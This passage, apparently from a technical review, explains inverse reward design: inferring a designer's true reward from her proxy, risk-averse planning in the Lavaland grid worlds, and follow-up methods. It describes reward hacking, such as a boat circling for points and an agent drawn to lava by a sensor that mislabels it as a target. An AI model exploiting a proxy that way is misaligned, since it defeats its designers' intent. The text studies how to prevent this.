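The normaliser compares the behaviour that the designer's proxy produces with the behaviour that other proxies would have produced. Without it, the inference would always favour the candidate rewards that give the chosen behaviour the highest return, including those that give every behaviour a high return and so don't explain why she chose this proxy over the others.

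### A worked example

Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target. Route D crosses six squares of dirt. Route G is shorter, with two squares of dirt and two of grass. The proxy Alice chose sends the robot along D, and the only other proxy she could have chosen would have sent it along G. The robot considers two candidates for her true reward and gives them equal prior probability.

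| Candidate | Dirt weight | Grass weight | Return on route D | Return on route G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −6 | −8 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −6 | −4 |

With $\beta = 1$, a designer with candidate 1's weights would choose the proxy for D with probability

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-8}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

For candidate 2, the probability is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4}) \approx 0.12$. The priors are equal and these two numbers add up to 1, so they are also the posterior probabilities. The robot concludes that Alice probably dislikes grass, but allows that she may have chosen poorly. With $\beta = 2$, the robot assumes she chooses more carefully, and the posterior becomes 0.98 to 0.02.

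Both candidates have the same numerator because each makes route D worth −6. All the evidence about grass therefore comes from the normaliser, which includes the route that Alice turned down. A third candidate that gave +1 for every square of either kind would make D worth 6, and its numerator would be about 160,000 times as large. Its likelihood would still be 0.88, the same as candidate 1's, because it also makes D two points better than G. The robot cannot tell from this choice alone whether Alice dislikes grass or enjoys long journeys.

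The result also depends on which proxies are on the menu. Suppose there were ten, nine leading to route D and one to route G. Even a designer who did not mind grass would then often choose a proxy that led to D, so with $\beta = 1$ the posterior for candidate 1 against candidate 2 would fall from 0.88 to 0.64. If all ten proxies led to D, the robot would learn nothing about grass from Alice's choice.

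As $\beta$ becomes very large, the probabilities turn into a set of inequalities. Jeon and colleagues describe this limit as a search for rewards under which the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. In the example where dirt has a weight of −1, route D is at least as good as G whenever the grass weight is −2 or lower, so the robot keeps only those weights.

The length of the weight vector also affects the likelihood, although it doesn't change which route is best. With $\beta = 1$, doubling candidate 1's weights doubles the gap between the routes to four points and raises the candidate's likelihood from 0.88 to 0.98. The value of $\beta$ therefore has a definite meaning only once the method's designer has fixed a scale for the candidates' weights.

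### What the training environment leaves open

Suppose each candidate also has a lava weight of either +10 or −10, with equal prior probability. No training route crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect any return, and the posterior still gives +10 and −10 equal probability however large $\beta$ is. A robot that takes the proxy literally would treat lava as harmless because the proxy gives it a weight of zero. The posterior represents the uncertainty about lava, but averaging +10 and −10 also gives zero, so the robot still needs a cautious way to choose actions from it.

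The even odds come entirely from the prior. If the prior had given a 90% chance that lava was bad, the posterior would also be 90%. The reviewer who asked about the normaliser also asked what to do about the prior, but conceded that no answer would be universal. A reasonable prior often has only a modest effect on features that vary in training, because the proxy also provides evidence about them, but for unfamiliar terrain the robot has only the prior.

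The robot learns about a feature only when the proxies on the menu lead to different amounts of it, so lava could also have been present in training without the robot learning anything about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the posterior does not change if every trajectory's features shift by the same amount $\phi_0$. The shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the normaliser by $\exp(\beta w^\top\phi_0)$, which cancels. For example, if both routes began with the same five squares of dirt, they would score −11 and −13 under candidate 1, and the posterior would stay at 0.88 to 0.12. If both routes had to cross the same square of lava, the lava weight would cancel in the same way.

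Features that always change together are a related problem. Suppose that on every route in a training boat race, the points earned equal the progress made. Weights of 2 on points and 0 on progress then give the same returns as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, so all three explain the designer's proxy equally well. If the boat later finds a lagoon where it can collect points without making progress, the posterior still includes the possibility that the designer cares only about progress. The same calculation therefore covers both omitted harms, like lava, and measures that stop tracking the goal.

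### Why the posterior is hard to calculate

The calculation takes a few lines with two routes and two proxies. But four features with twenty possible weights each give 160,000 proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how that proxy would make it behave in training. With dozens of features, there are far too many proxies to list.

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, explain why Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for exploring a distribution with too many candidates to sum over, fails here. The method proposes random moves from one candidate to another and accepts or rejects each move by comparing their probabilities. A normaliser that both candidates share cancels in this comparison, so it never has to be calculated. If the normaliser depends on the candidate, it does not cancel, and each step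 requires the ratio $\tilde Z(w)/\tilde Z(w')$, which may be impossible to calculate. Such a distribution is called doubly intractable because the method gives an exact answer only after infinitely many steps, and each step is itself infeasible.

Murray and colleagues' exchange algorithm avoids computing the unknown normalisers for some models. When it considers a new candidate, it simulates an observation from that candidate's model and checks how well both the old and the new candidate explain it, which makes the normalisers cancel. For inverse reward design, the robot would have to simulate which proxy a designer with weights $w'$ would have written, with exactly the right probabilities. This is difficult when the probabilities depend on solving a planning problem for every proxy in a very large set.

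Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the normaliser in two ways. Murray and colleagues note that such approximations can be useful, but warn that the resulting Markov chain does not converge to the correct distribution.

### Approximation by sampling proxies

The first approximation replaces the full menu with a random sample of $N$ proxies. Let $\phi_i$ be the feature counts that result from optimising the $i$-th sampled proxy in training, and $\phi_w$ the counts from optimising the candidate $w$ itself. The approximate normaliser is

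$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i)$$

The robot can plan for the sampled proxies once and reuse the results for every candidate, so only the first term requires a new plan each time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that including the first term helped in practice, and the worked example suggests why. Suppose the sample contains only the proxy for route D. Without the first term, every candidate's normaliser equals its numerator, so both candidates seem to explain Alice's choice perfectly and the posterior stays at even odds. The first term adds route G, the route that candidate 2 prefers, to candidate 2's normaliser. Candidate 2's likelihood falls to 0.12, while candidate 1's is 0.5, so the posterior for candidate 1 rises to 0.81, much closer to the correct 0.88.

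Different versions of the paper print the first term differently. One has $w^\top\phi_w$ with no exponential, which cannot be right. For candidate 1 in the example, it would add −6 to a sum of very small positive numbers, making the normaliser negative and therefore the probability negative too. The conference proceedings have $\exp(w^\top\phi_w)$, without $\beta$. Omitting $\beta$ makes no difference when $\beta = 1$, but with $\beta = 2$ and both proxies in the sample, it would leave the posterior for candidate 1 at 0.88 instead of raising it to 0.98. A third version has $\exp(\beta w^\top\phi_w)$, as in the formula above. Only this version agrees with the definition of $\tilde Z(w)$, in which every proxy contributes a term of the same form, so the other two are probably misprints.

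### Approximation by imaginary demonstrations

The second approximation replaces the menu of proxies with the set of all trajectories in the training environment:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\!\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\!\beta}, \qquad \hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

With equal priors, this is the posterior from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method that infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The method assumes a person demonstrates each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Multiplying the probabilities of $\beta$ independent demonstrations gives the formula above.

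The robot plans in the training environment using the proxy reward and records the average feature counts. It then infers the true reward as if a person had given it $\beta$ demonstrations with those counts. The better it thinks the designer is at writing rewards, the larger it makes $\beta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find it unsurprising that this works, since in their model a proxy reward only conveys which behaviour is good in training.

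If D and G are the only possible trajectories, this approximation gives exactly the same posterior for candidates 1 and 2 as the full calculation. The two methods differ for a candidate with a grass weight of −2, under which both routes are worth the same. A designer with those weights would choose the proxy for D half the time, however careful she was. But if she gave ten independent demonstrations, all ten would follow D only about one time in a thousand. With $\beta = 10$, the full calculation makes candidate 1 twice as probable as this one, while the approximation gives candidate 1 a probability of 99.7%.

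The approximation counts one careful choice as many separate pieces of evidence, so it can be overconfident about features that varied in training. It does not become overconfident about lava, because no training trajectory crosses lava. The lava weight still cancels, so the imaginary demonstrations provide no information about it.

### Relation to inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning starts from what a person does, such as the route Alice takes when she drives the robot herself. Inverse reward design starts from a reward function she wrote and uses the robot's predicted behaviour to interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the two as complementary. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell suggests that AI researchers had good reason to settle on reward functions, because they convey a lot of information about a goal. Someone who has to be cautious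 about a written reward need not discard it and ask for demonstrations.

Jeon and colleagues show that several kinds of human feedback fit the same formula. In each, a person picks from a set of options that each correspond to some robot behaviour, and she is more likely to pick options whose behaviour has a higher true return.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option represents |
|---|---|---|
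| Comparison | Two trajectories that the robot shows her | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Stopping at that point or carrying on |
| Proxy reward | Every proxy she could have written | What the robot does when it plans with that proxy |

When a robot asks a person to compare options, it knows what the options are because it presented them, but when it is given a proxy reward, it has to guess which other proxies the designer might have written. Jeon and colleagues point out that if the robot guesses these options wrong, it can infer the wrong reward, as it would in the example with ten proxies.

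### Relation to the interpretation of language

People make similar inferences from what a speaker could have said but did not. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, although it would be literally true if they all were. A listener reasons that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation.

Recent models of pragmatic language understanding have two levels. At the lower level, an imaginary literal listener takes each sentence at face value, and the speaker chooses her words for the effect they would have on that listener. At the higher level, a pragmatic listener infers from her words what she must have meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design has the same structure. The literal listener is a robot that maximises the proxy reward, the speaker is the designer, and the pragmatic listener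 is a robot that infers the true reward from the designer's choice of proxy.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a model of advice. A speaker knows which mushrooms are tasty and which are toxic, and helps a listener choose among them. She can give an instruction that names one mushroom, or a description that assigns one feature, such as spots, a value from −2 to 2. There are nine kinds of mushroom and six features, and the listener sees three kinds at a time.

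The speaker's horizon $H$ is the number of choices she wants to help with. She can see the first set of mushrooms but not the later ones, so she chooses an utterance $u$ with the highest value of

$$U(u) = U_{\text{present}}(u) + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

The first term is the listener's expected reward on the visible mushrooms, and the second is the average of that expected reward over all possible sets of mushrooms. A horizon of 1 corresponds to a reward designer who considers only a known training environment.

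In simulations, speakers with short horizons often gave instructions or exaggerated. Such a speaker may falsely say that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 because the claim leads the listener to the right mushroom in the current set. The claim resembles a proxy that works in training but would mislead an agent elsewhere. Speakers with a horizon above 2 used only descriptions, which were more often useful in later sets.

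Sumers and colleagues found that a pragmatic listener who knew the speaker's horizon chose better mushrooms in later sets than a literal listener did. The gain was especially large with short-horizon speakers, whose words were the least reliable when taken literally. But a listener who assumed too long a horizon treated advice about one set of mushrooms as general knowledge and did worse than the literal listener.

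The same error could make inverse reward design harmful. A robot that wrongly believed Alice had tested it near lava would conclude from the missing penalty that she didn't mind if it drove in. The original method avoids this by assuming the robot knows the training environment exactly. Sumers and colleagues relax that assumption by having the listener infer the speaker's horizon and the reward together. This listener drew more cautious conclusions about the reward and reliably did better than the literal listener. All the speakers were simulated and followed the model exactly, so the results do not show how well the method would work with people.

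## Planning under an uncertain reward, and the Lavaland experiments

Once a robot has a posterior over rewards, it still needs a rule for choosing a route. The usual rule is to choose the route with the highest expected reward. If rewards are weighted sums of features, this rule makes no use of the uncertainty in the posterior, because

$$\mathbb E_w\big[\,w^\top\phi(\xi)\,\big] = \big(\mathbb E_w[w]\big)^{\!\top}\phi(\xi)$$

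The left side is the return of a route averaged over all the candidate weights, and the right side is its return under the average weights. The robot therefore behaves as if it were certain of the average reward, however much the candidates differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used risk-averse planning, in which the robot chooses the plan with the highest worst-case return across the plausible rewards. They tested it in Lavaland, a set of grid worlds containing lava that the designer had not planned for.

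### Two routes past the lava

Suppose the robot can reach its target by a direct route with two squares of dirt and one of lava, or by a detour with five squares of dirt. Dirt has a weight of −1. As in the earlier example, the lava weight is either +10 or −10, with equal probability.

| Route | Return if lava is +10 | Return if lava is −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | −12 | −2 | −12 |
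| Detour | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. A robot that takes the proxy literally also crosses it, because the proxy gives lava a weight of zero and the direct route again scores −2. A risk-averse robot takes the detour because it scores the direct route at −12 and the detour at −5.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell says that maximising expected reward will usually not differ much from maximising the proxy. The two can differ on familiar terrain. In the example where the grass weight was −3 with probability 0.88 and −1 otherwise, the robot would plan with the average, −2.76, whatever number Alice had written. But her tests gave no information about lava, so the average weight for lava is the average of the prior.

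Crossing the lava is a sensible choice if the odds are even. Hadfield-Menell conceded that, as far as the robot could tell, the lava might be a magic carpet that would carry it straight to the target. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that this would be uncertainty about what lava does, not about its reward. He suggested a different case, in which the robot can drive through lava unharmed but anyone who then touches the robot gets burned.

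People avoid lava because they do not think the odds are even. If the probability of the −10 weight were above 65%, the expected-value planner would take the detour too. It would also take the detour at even odds if the bad weight were −100 and the good one +10, since the direct route would then average −47. Hadfield-Menell says that the paper used a symmetric prior for convenience, and that a better one would allow for catastrophic failures. Filan pointed out that making extreme weights more likely in both directions would not help, because they would still cancel, so the prior has to be asymmetric.

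Risk-averse planning produces similar caution without requiring the designer to say how likely a catastrophe is. Hadfield-Menell describes it as a heuristic and leaves open exactly when it is appropriate. The caution comes from the planning rule, so the designer needs a reason to think that unfamiliar things are more often harmful than helpful.

### How cautious the rule is

To apply the rule, the robot draws a set of weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ from its posterior and chooses

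$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

This formula depends only on which weights appear in the sample, not on how probable each one is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that lava is bad. Ten draws will include a weight that penalizes lava about 10% of the time, and a hundred draws will include one about 63% of the time. The robot's caution therefore depends partly on the number of draws.

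The same caution makes the robot miss opportunities. If the unfamiliar square contains a pot of gold worth 10 points, the robot has the same posterior as before, takes the same detour and ends up 13 points worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar things will be a better use of the posterior.

A robot can also plan cautiously by subtracting a penalty for variance. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares routes planned for the worst of 100 sampled rewards with routes planned by subtracting 100 times the variance of each state's reward. In the example, a robot using either rule avoids the lava, where the variance is 100 and the penalty is therefore 10,000. The rules differ when the robot knows that something is good but not how good. If a pot of gold is worth either 10 or 30 points, a worst-case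 planner will make a short trip to collect it, because it gains at least 10. The variance is again 100, so a robot that subtracts the variance penalty stays away.

### The worst case for a route or for each step

The formula above finds one reward that is worst for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst reward separately at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s_t\in\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

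Taking the worst case separately for each state is more conservative than taking it for a whole route, because different steps can use different rewards. It is also easier to compute, because each state has a single pessimistic reward and the robot can use any ordinary planning method. The worst case for a whole route does not break down into rewards for single states, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to linear programming as a way to solve it.

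The two rules can lead to different routes when there are several unfamiliar kinds of terrain. Suppose a route crosses two squares of dirt, one of lava and one of ice, and the robot has drawn only two sets of weights. One set has lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other has the reverse. The route is worth −2 under both, so a robot that evaluates whole routes will take it over a detour worth −5. A robot that evaluates each step separately counts the lava and the ice as −10 each, so it scores the route at −22 and takes the detour.

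If the lava and ice weights are independent, the true worst case is also −22, but it occurs only under a reward that makes both bad, and neither draw did. The problem grows with the number of unfamiliar terrains. With ten, each equally likely to be good or bad, a sample of 20 rewards has only about a 2% chance of including one that makes all ten bad. The same sample is almost certain to include, for each terrain, at least one reward that makes it bad, which is all the step-by-step rule requires.

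In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case at each step was substantially more robust, and they suspect the advantage comes from an imperfect sample of the posterior. With a perfect sample, the step-by-step rule could be too pessimistic. If the designer's proxy had shown that exactly one of lava and ice was bad, −22 would be impossible, but the robot would still take a detour to avoid it.

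### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell recalls in the AXRP interview that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took a long time to find out why. The posterior depends only on differences in return between routes, so adding the same constant to every route's return doesn't change it. Approximate inference gives each sampled reward an arbitrary constant.

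The constants do not affect a robot that maximises expected reward, because they change every route's average by the same amount. But they can decide which reward is the worst case. Suppose the sampled reward with lava at −10 includes a constant of 30. It then gives 18 for the direct route and 25 for the detour. The reward with lava at +10 still gives 8 and −5, so it is the worst case for both routes. A robot that maximises worst-case reward therefore takes the direct route and drives over the lava.

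Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two actions. If the programmer subtracts the second action's features from those of both, the second action is worth zero under every candidate reward, and the first is worth less than zero under any candidate that gives the second a higher reward. The robot will therefore choose the second action unless every candidate gives the first a higher reward. If the programmer subtracts the first action's features instead, the robot will favour the first action. The posterior is the same in both cases, and the choice of zero point is usually arbitrary.

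The remedy is to measure each route against a reference point that is worth the same under every candidate:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; \big(w_i^\top\phi(\xi) - c_i\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the value that candidate $i$ gives to the reference point. Any constant in the candidate is also in $c_i$, so it cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Remaining at the start is worth zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is.
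- **The training feature counts.** The reference is the average behaviour that the proxy produced in training. An uncertain robot tries to reproduce the features of that behaviour.
- **The other available trajectories.** Here $c_i = \log\int \exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, which is large when candidate $i$ offers a lot of reward somewhere. A route scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

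These choices can lead to opposite decisions. The table applies them to the lava example, using the six squares of dirt on route D as the training behaviour. It also includes the direct route as a reference point to show the effect in the two-action example.

| Reference point | Worst case, direct route | Worst case, detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −5 | Detour |
| The direct route | 0 | −13 | Direct |
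| Initial state, if it is dirt | −9 | 0 | Detour |
| Training feature counts | −6 | 1 | Detour |
| Other available trajectories | −7 | −13 | Direct |

In the last row, the robot takes the direct route across the lava, which may be surprising. If lava is bad, this route is 7 points worse than the detour, but if lava is good, the detour is 13 points worse. Because each route is measured against the alternative, missing a windfall counts as a loss, and here it is the larger loss.

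In the preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually made it possible to find a route like one from training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation, because a robot in a very different place might have no such route.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell concludes more generally that somebody has to specify the reference point, which determines what the robot falls back on when it does not know what is good. The robot cannot infer this fallback, because doing so would require the knowledge it lacks. Inverse reward design therefore still requires the designer to decide what the robot should do in unfamiliar situations, although she needs to specify only one fallback and not a penalty for every possible hazard.

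### The Lavaland maps and conditions

Lavaland is a grid in which the robot can move up, down, left or right. The squares are dirt, grass, lava or a target. Under the true reward, the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated the maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring squares match. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which kept the ratio of dirt to grass the same.

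The Lavaland experiments compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and risk-averse planning. One of the latter estimated the posterior by sampling proxies, and another by using imaginary demonstrations. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

The experiments had four conditions. In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise all four types of terrain and had a separate feature for lava. Training contained no lava, so the proxy's lava weight was uninformative, and a robot that took the proxy literally might drive straight across lava.

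The reward-hacking condition had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. They correspond to points and progress in the boat race. A proxy that relies on the first sensor treats lava as a target, but the posterior also includes rewards that rely on the second.

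Suppose a target is worth 10 points, grass −2 and each step −1, and the nearest real target is 8 steps further away than a square of lava. After the extra steps, the real target is worth 2 points, whichever sensor is right. The literal robot values the lava at 10. If each sensor is equally likely to be the one that matters, the lava is worth 4 on average and −2 in the worst case. Only the risk-averse robot goes to the real target, because it compares the options by their worst case.

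Both of these conditions give the robot features that separate the possibilities neatly. In the side-effect condition, it even has a lava detector that the designer had no reason to build. The two harder conditions remove this help. Each square produces 50 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the terrain, and none of the numbers identifies lava. The designer wants to give targets +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and has forgotten that lava might exist. She can write her proxy in either of two ways:

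- **Raw observations.** She collects 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets, and fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers.
- **Classifier features.** She trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attaches her three rewards to the labels.

Neither proxy can score lava sensibly, because the linear formula gives it an arbitrary value and the classifier labels it as some other terrain. But many other weightings of the 50 numbers would also have produced good behaviour in training, and some of them penalise lava. A risk-averse robot can therefore avoid lava even if it has no concept of lava.

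### Results and their limits

The robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking conditions. The results with raw observations were similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported the rates only in a chart. One of the paper's conference reviewers asked what the chart's error bars meant (NeurIPS, 2017), but the published version does not explain them.

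All the robots did worse with classifier features. The literal robot relies on the classifier's labels, so a single mislabelled square can attract it. If the classifier had a one-in-three chance of labelling any given lava square as a target, a map with five lava squares would contain at least one false target 87% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a different reason why inverse reward design had difficulty. The robot was looking for a reward that was linear in the 50 numbers, but the behaviour it had to explain came from a proxy on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. The robot therefore had to find a linear reward that fitted the behaviour at all, as well as work out how uncertain to be about it. With raw observations, the proxy was already linear, so fitting was much easier.

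The experiment shows that one method can reduce both side effects and reward hacking, at least in small grids. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not report how often the robots reached a target or how much longer their routes were, so the experiment does not show how much the robots' caution hurt their performance.

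The main comparison also changed two things at once, because the literal robot had neither a posterior nor a cautious planner and the others had both. It didn't include a robot that simply avoided any terrain missing from training. That rule would have worked in the side-effect condition, where lava had its own feature. It would be harder to apply in the other conditions, where lava resembles familiar terrain or has no label, so those conditions are better evidence that the inference itself is useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used the side-effect and reward-hacking setups in their preliminary comparison of planning methods, so they had partly tuned the planner to problems they then reported results on.

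No person wrote a reward function for the experiment. In the two simpler conditions, the proxies were random, and in the harder ones, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the designer's values. The experiment therefore does not test the assumption that real designers choose proxies that work well in training. One NeurIPS reviewer called the environments "simple toy MDPs" suitable for illustration, and wanted to see the method used on a real problem with a reward from a human.

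*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) tested a related method in a more realistic setting, a three-dimensional simulation of a robot crossing terrain. The method learned from human demonstrations instead of a written proxy reward, and used its uncertainty about the reward to plan cautiously. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, and took less risk than related methods in all three.

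## Later methods that treat the proxy reward as evidence

In the Lavaland experiments, nobody wrote a reward by hand after watching a robot, and the robot had only one proxy to learn from. Several later methods collect more evidence from the designer, such as a separate reward for each environment, a choice between candidate rewards or a revision for a new test case. Other methods don't model the designer, and instead use people's comparisons to correct the proxy or keep the agent close to behaviour for which the proxy was a good guide.

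### One reward for each environment

A designer who wants a reward to work in several environments usually tunes one set of weights for all of them. A change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in another, so she keeps readjusting the weights. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let her write a separate reward for each environment, then use inference to combine them.

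Suppose she writes proxies $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ for environments $\tilde M_1, \dots, \tilde M_N$, and considers only one environment at a time. The posterior is then a product:

$$P(w \mid \text{all } N \text{ proxies}) \;\propto\; P(w)\times P(\tilde w_1 \mid w, \tilde M_1)\times\dots\times P(\tilde w_N \mid w, \tilde M_N)$$

Each factor after the prior is the observation model from inverse reward design. In the earlier example, Alice's choice of the dirt route gave a probability of 0.88 that she disliked grass, or odds of about 7 to 1. If she made the same choice in a second environment with the same returns, the odds would rise to about 55 to 1 and the probability to 0.98.

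Averaging the weights would work badly. Suppose only one of five rooms contains a vase. The vase weight does not affect the robot in the other four rooms, so the designer may leave it at zero there, and averaging would cut the vase penalty to a fifth. In the product, those four rewards provide no evidence about vases and leave the penalty unchanged.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid worlds, either one world at a time or all together. In another, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. The researchers showed participants the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked for a reward that reproduced it. They then measured regret, the shortfall in true return, in new environments.

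Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use.

Some of this improvement might have come from inference rather than from splitting up the task. To check this, the researchers also inferred a posterior from each participant's single joint reward. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, though separate rewards still did significantly better. The result supports using inverse reward design on rewards that people wrote. It also shows that inference can help without cautious planning, because the robots maximised expected reward.

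In follow-up studies with a wider range of grid worlds, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. The designer still had to balance all the terrains at once when all five were present, and the task was easy with either method when there were only two. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

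Rewards took longer to tune in environments where few of them produced the right path, but these environments led to lower regret. A reward that works in such an environment is more likely to be close to the true reward.

Participants always saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce. They did not have to work out what they wanted or remember a hazard that was missing from the screen, so the studies provide little evidence about omissions such as forgetting lava.

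### Questions about second-best behaviour

A proxy reward that works in training shows which behaviour the designer likes best there, but not how she ranks the other behaviours. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues addressed this by having the agent give her a few candidate rewards from which to choose the best.

In their example, Alice wants an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights until the agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, but never thinks about overnight flights because the agent has not wrongly picked one. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight. Ordinary inverse reward design could not have determined how much she dislikes overnight flights, since her proxy showed only that the $7 flight was best. The agent could instead have asked her to choose between two rewards,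 one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her answer would help show how much she would pay to avoid flying overnight.

The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$I(Q) = H[\tilde w \mid Q, D] \;-\; \mathbb E_{r^*}\big[H[\tilde w \mid Q, r^*]\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of rewards Alice can choose from, $D$ is the record of her earlier answers, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true reward, which comes only from noise in her answers.

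If the agent would buy the same flight under both rewards offered, it cannot predict her answer, so the first term is 1 bit. Knowing her true reward would not help, so the second term is also 1 bit and the question provides no information. For a choice between the dirt and grass routes, the first term is also 1 bit. But knowing her true reward would let the agent predict her answer with probability 0.88, whichever candidate it is, so the second term is 0.53 bits and the question provides 0.47 bits of information.

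Several small questions can reveal more than a single large one. If a designer never makes mistakes, asking her to pick the best of five proxies has five possible answers, while asking her to compare them in pairs can reveal her full ranking, which has 120 possibilities. Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which the agent fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest.

The tests used a flight-shopping task and a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five small questions, even ones chosen at random, regret in new environments was lower than with full inverse reward design. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results considerably.

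The method could also infer a true reward with interactions between features when its queries used only weighted sums of features, because it learns from the behaviour that each proxy produces. But when the researchers restricted the candidates for the true reward to weighted sums, the agent still performed badly after its posterior had become narrow, so a narrow posterior does not prove that the agent has found the true reward.

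The designers in these tests were all simulated and followed the observation model, so the experiments do not show how accurately people would answer. The questions also concern a fixed training environment, so if that environment contains no lava, Alice's answers cannot show what she thinks of lava.

### Proposing new test environments

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot also chooses the environment. It searches a set of simulated environments for the one where the designer's next reward would give it the most information about her aim. She watches how the robot behaves there and writes a reward, either for that environment alone or for all the environments so far. The robot then updates its posterior and searches again.

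An environment is informative if rewards that explain all the designer's earlier choices lead to different behaviour in it. The current proxy often fails in these environments, although the search does not look for failures directly. If the designer realises that the reward needs a new feature, the robot adds a weight for that feature and recalculates the posterior, reusing all her earlier proxies as evidence.

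The experiments used a simulated self-driving car that had to merge into the leftmost lane past other cars and obstacles. He and Dragan compared informative environments with random ones and with environments that looked hardest because cars and obstacles were closest. With simulated designers, the informative environments led to significantly lower regret than either alternative.

The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. There was no written true reward for comparison, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and driving off the track. Rewards designed on informative environments produced the fewest violations on average.

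The environments that looked hardest tended to repeat crowded scenes that the designer had already dealt with. An informative environment could look easy. In one, the robot's car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In some of the cases that experts rated as clear failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations alone would have missed them. These included several cases in which the car narrowly avoided a collision.

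The robot can propose only environments that the simulator can generate, so it would never propose one with lava if the simulator didn't include lava. According to He and Dragan, the method works best when the simulated environments cover every situation the robot will meet, and situations very different from the simulated ones may still cause unexpected failures. The search is also slow, because the robot has to plan for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that would be 100,000 planning problems in each round.

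### Repairing a proxy from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \tilde r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the next state as input. It starts at zero, so the agent first trains on the proxy alone. A person then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an existing method for the same task. The algorithm fits $g$ to these comparisons, and the agent trains on the corrected reward.

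A comparison can show that the proxy is wrong without showing how to repair it. Suppose the proxy gives 100 points to a boat that circles and 60 to one that finishes the race, and the person prefers the one that finishes. Adding 50 points for finishing would reverse the order, and so would subtracting 50 for circling. The algorithm chooses between such repairs by minimising a sum of three terms:

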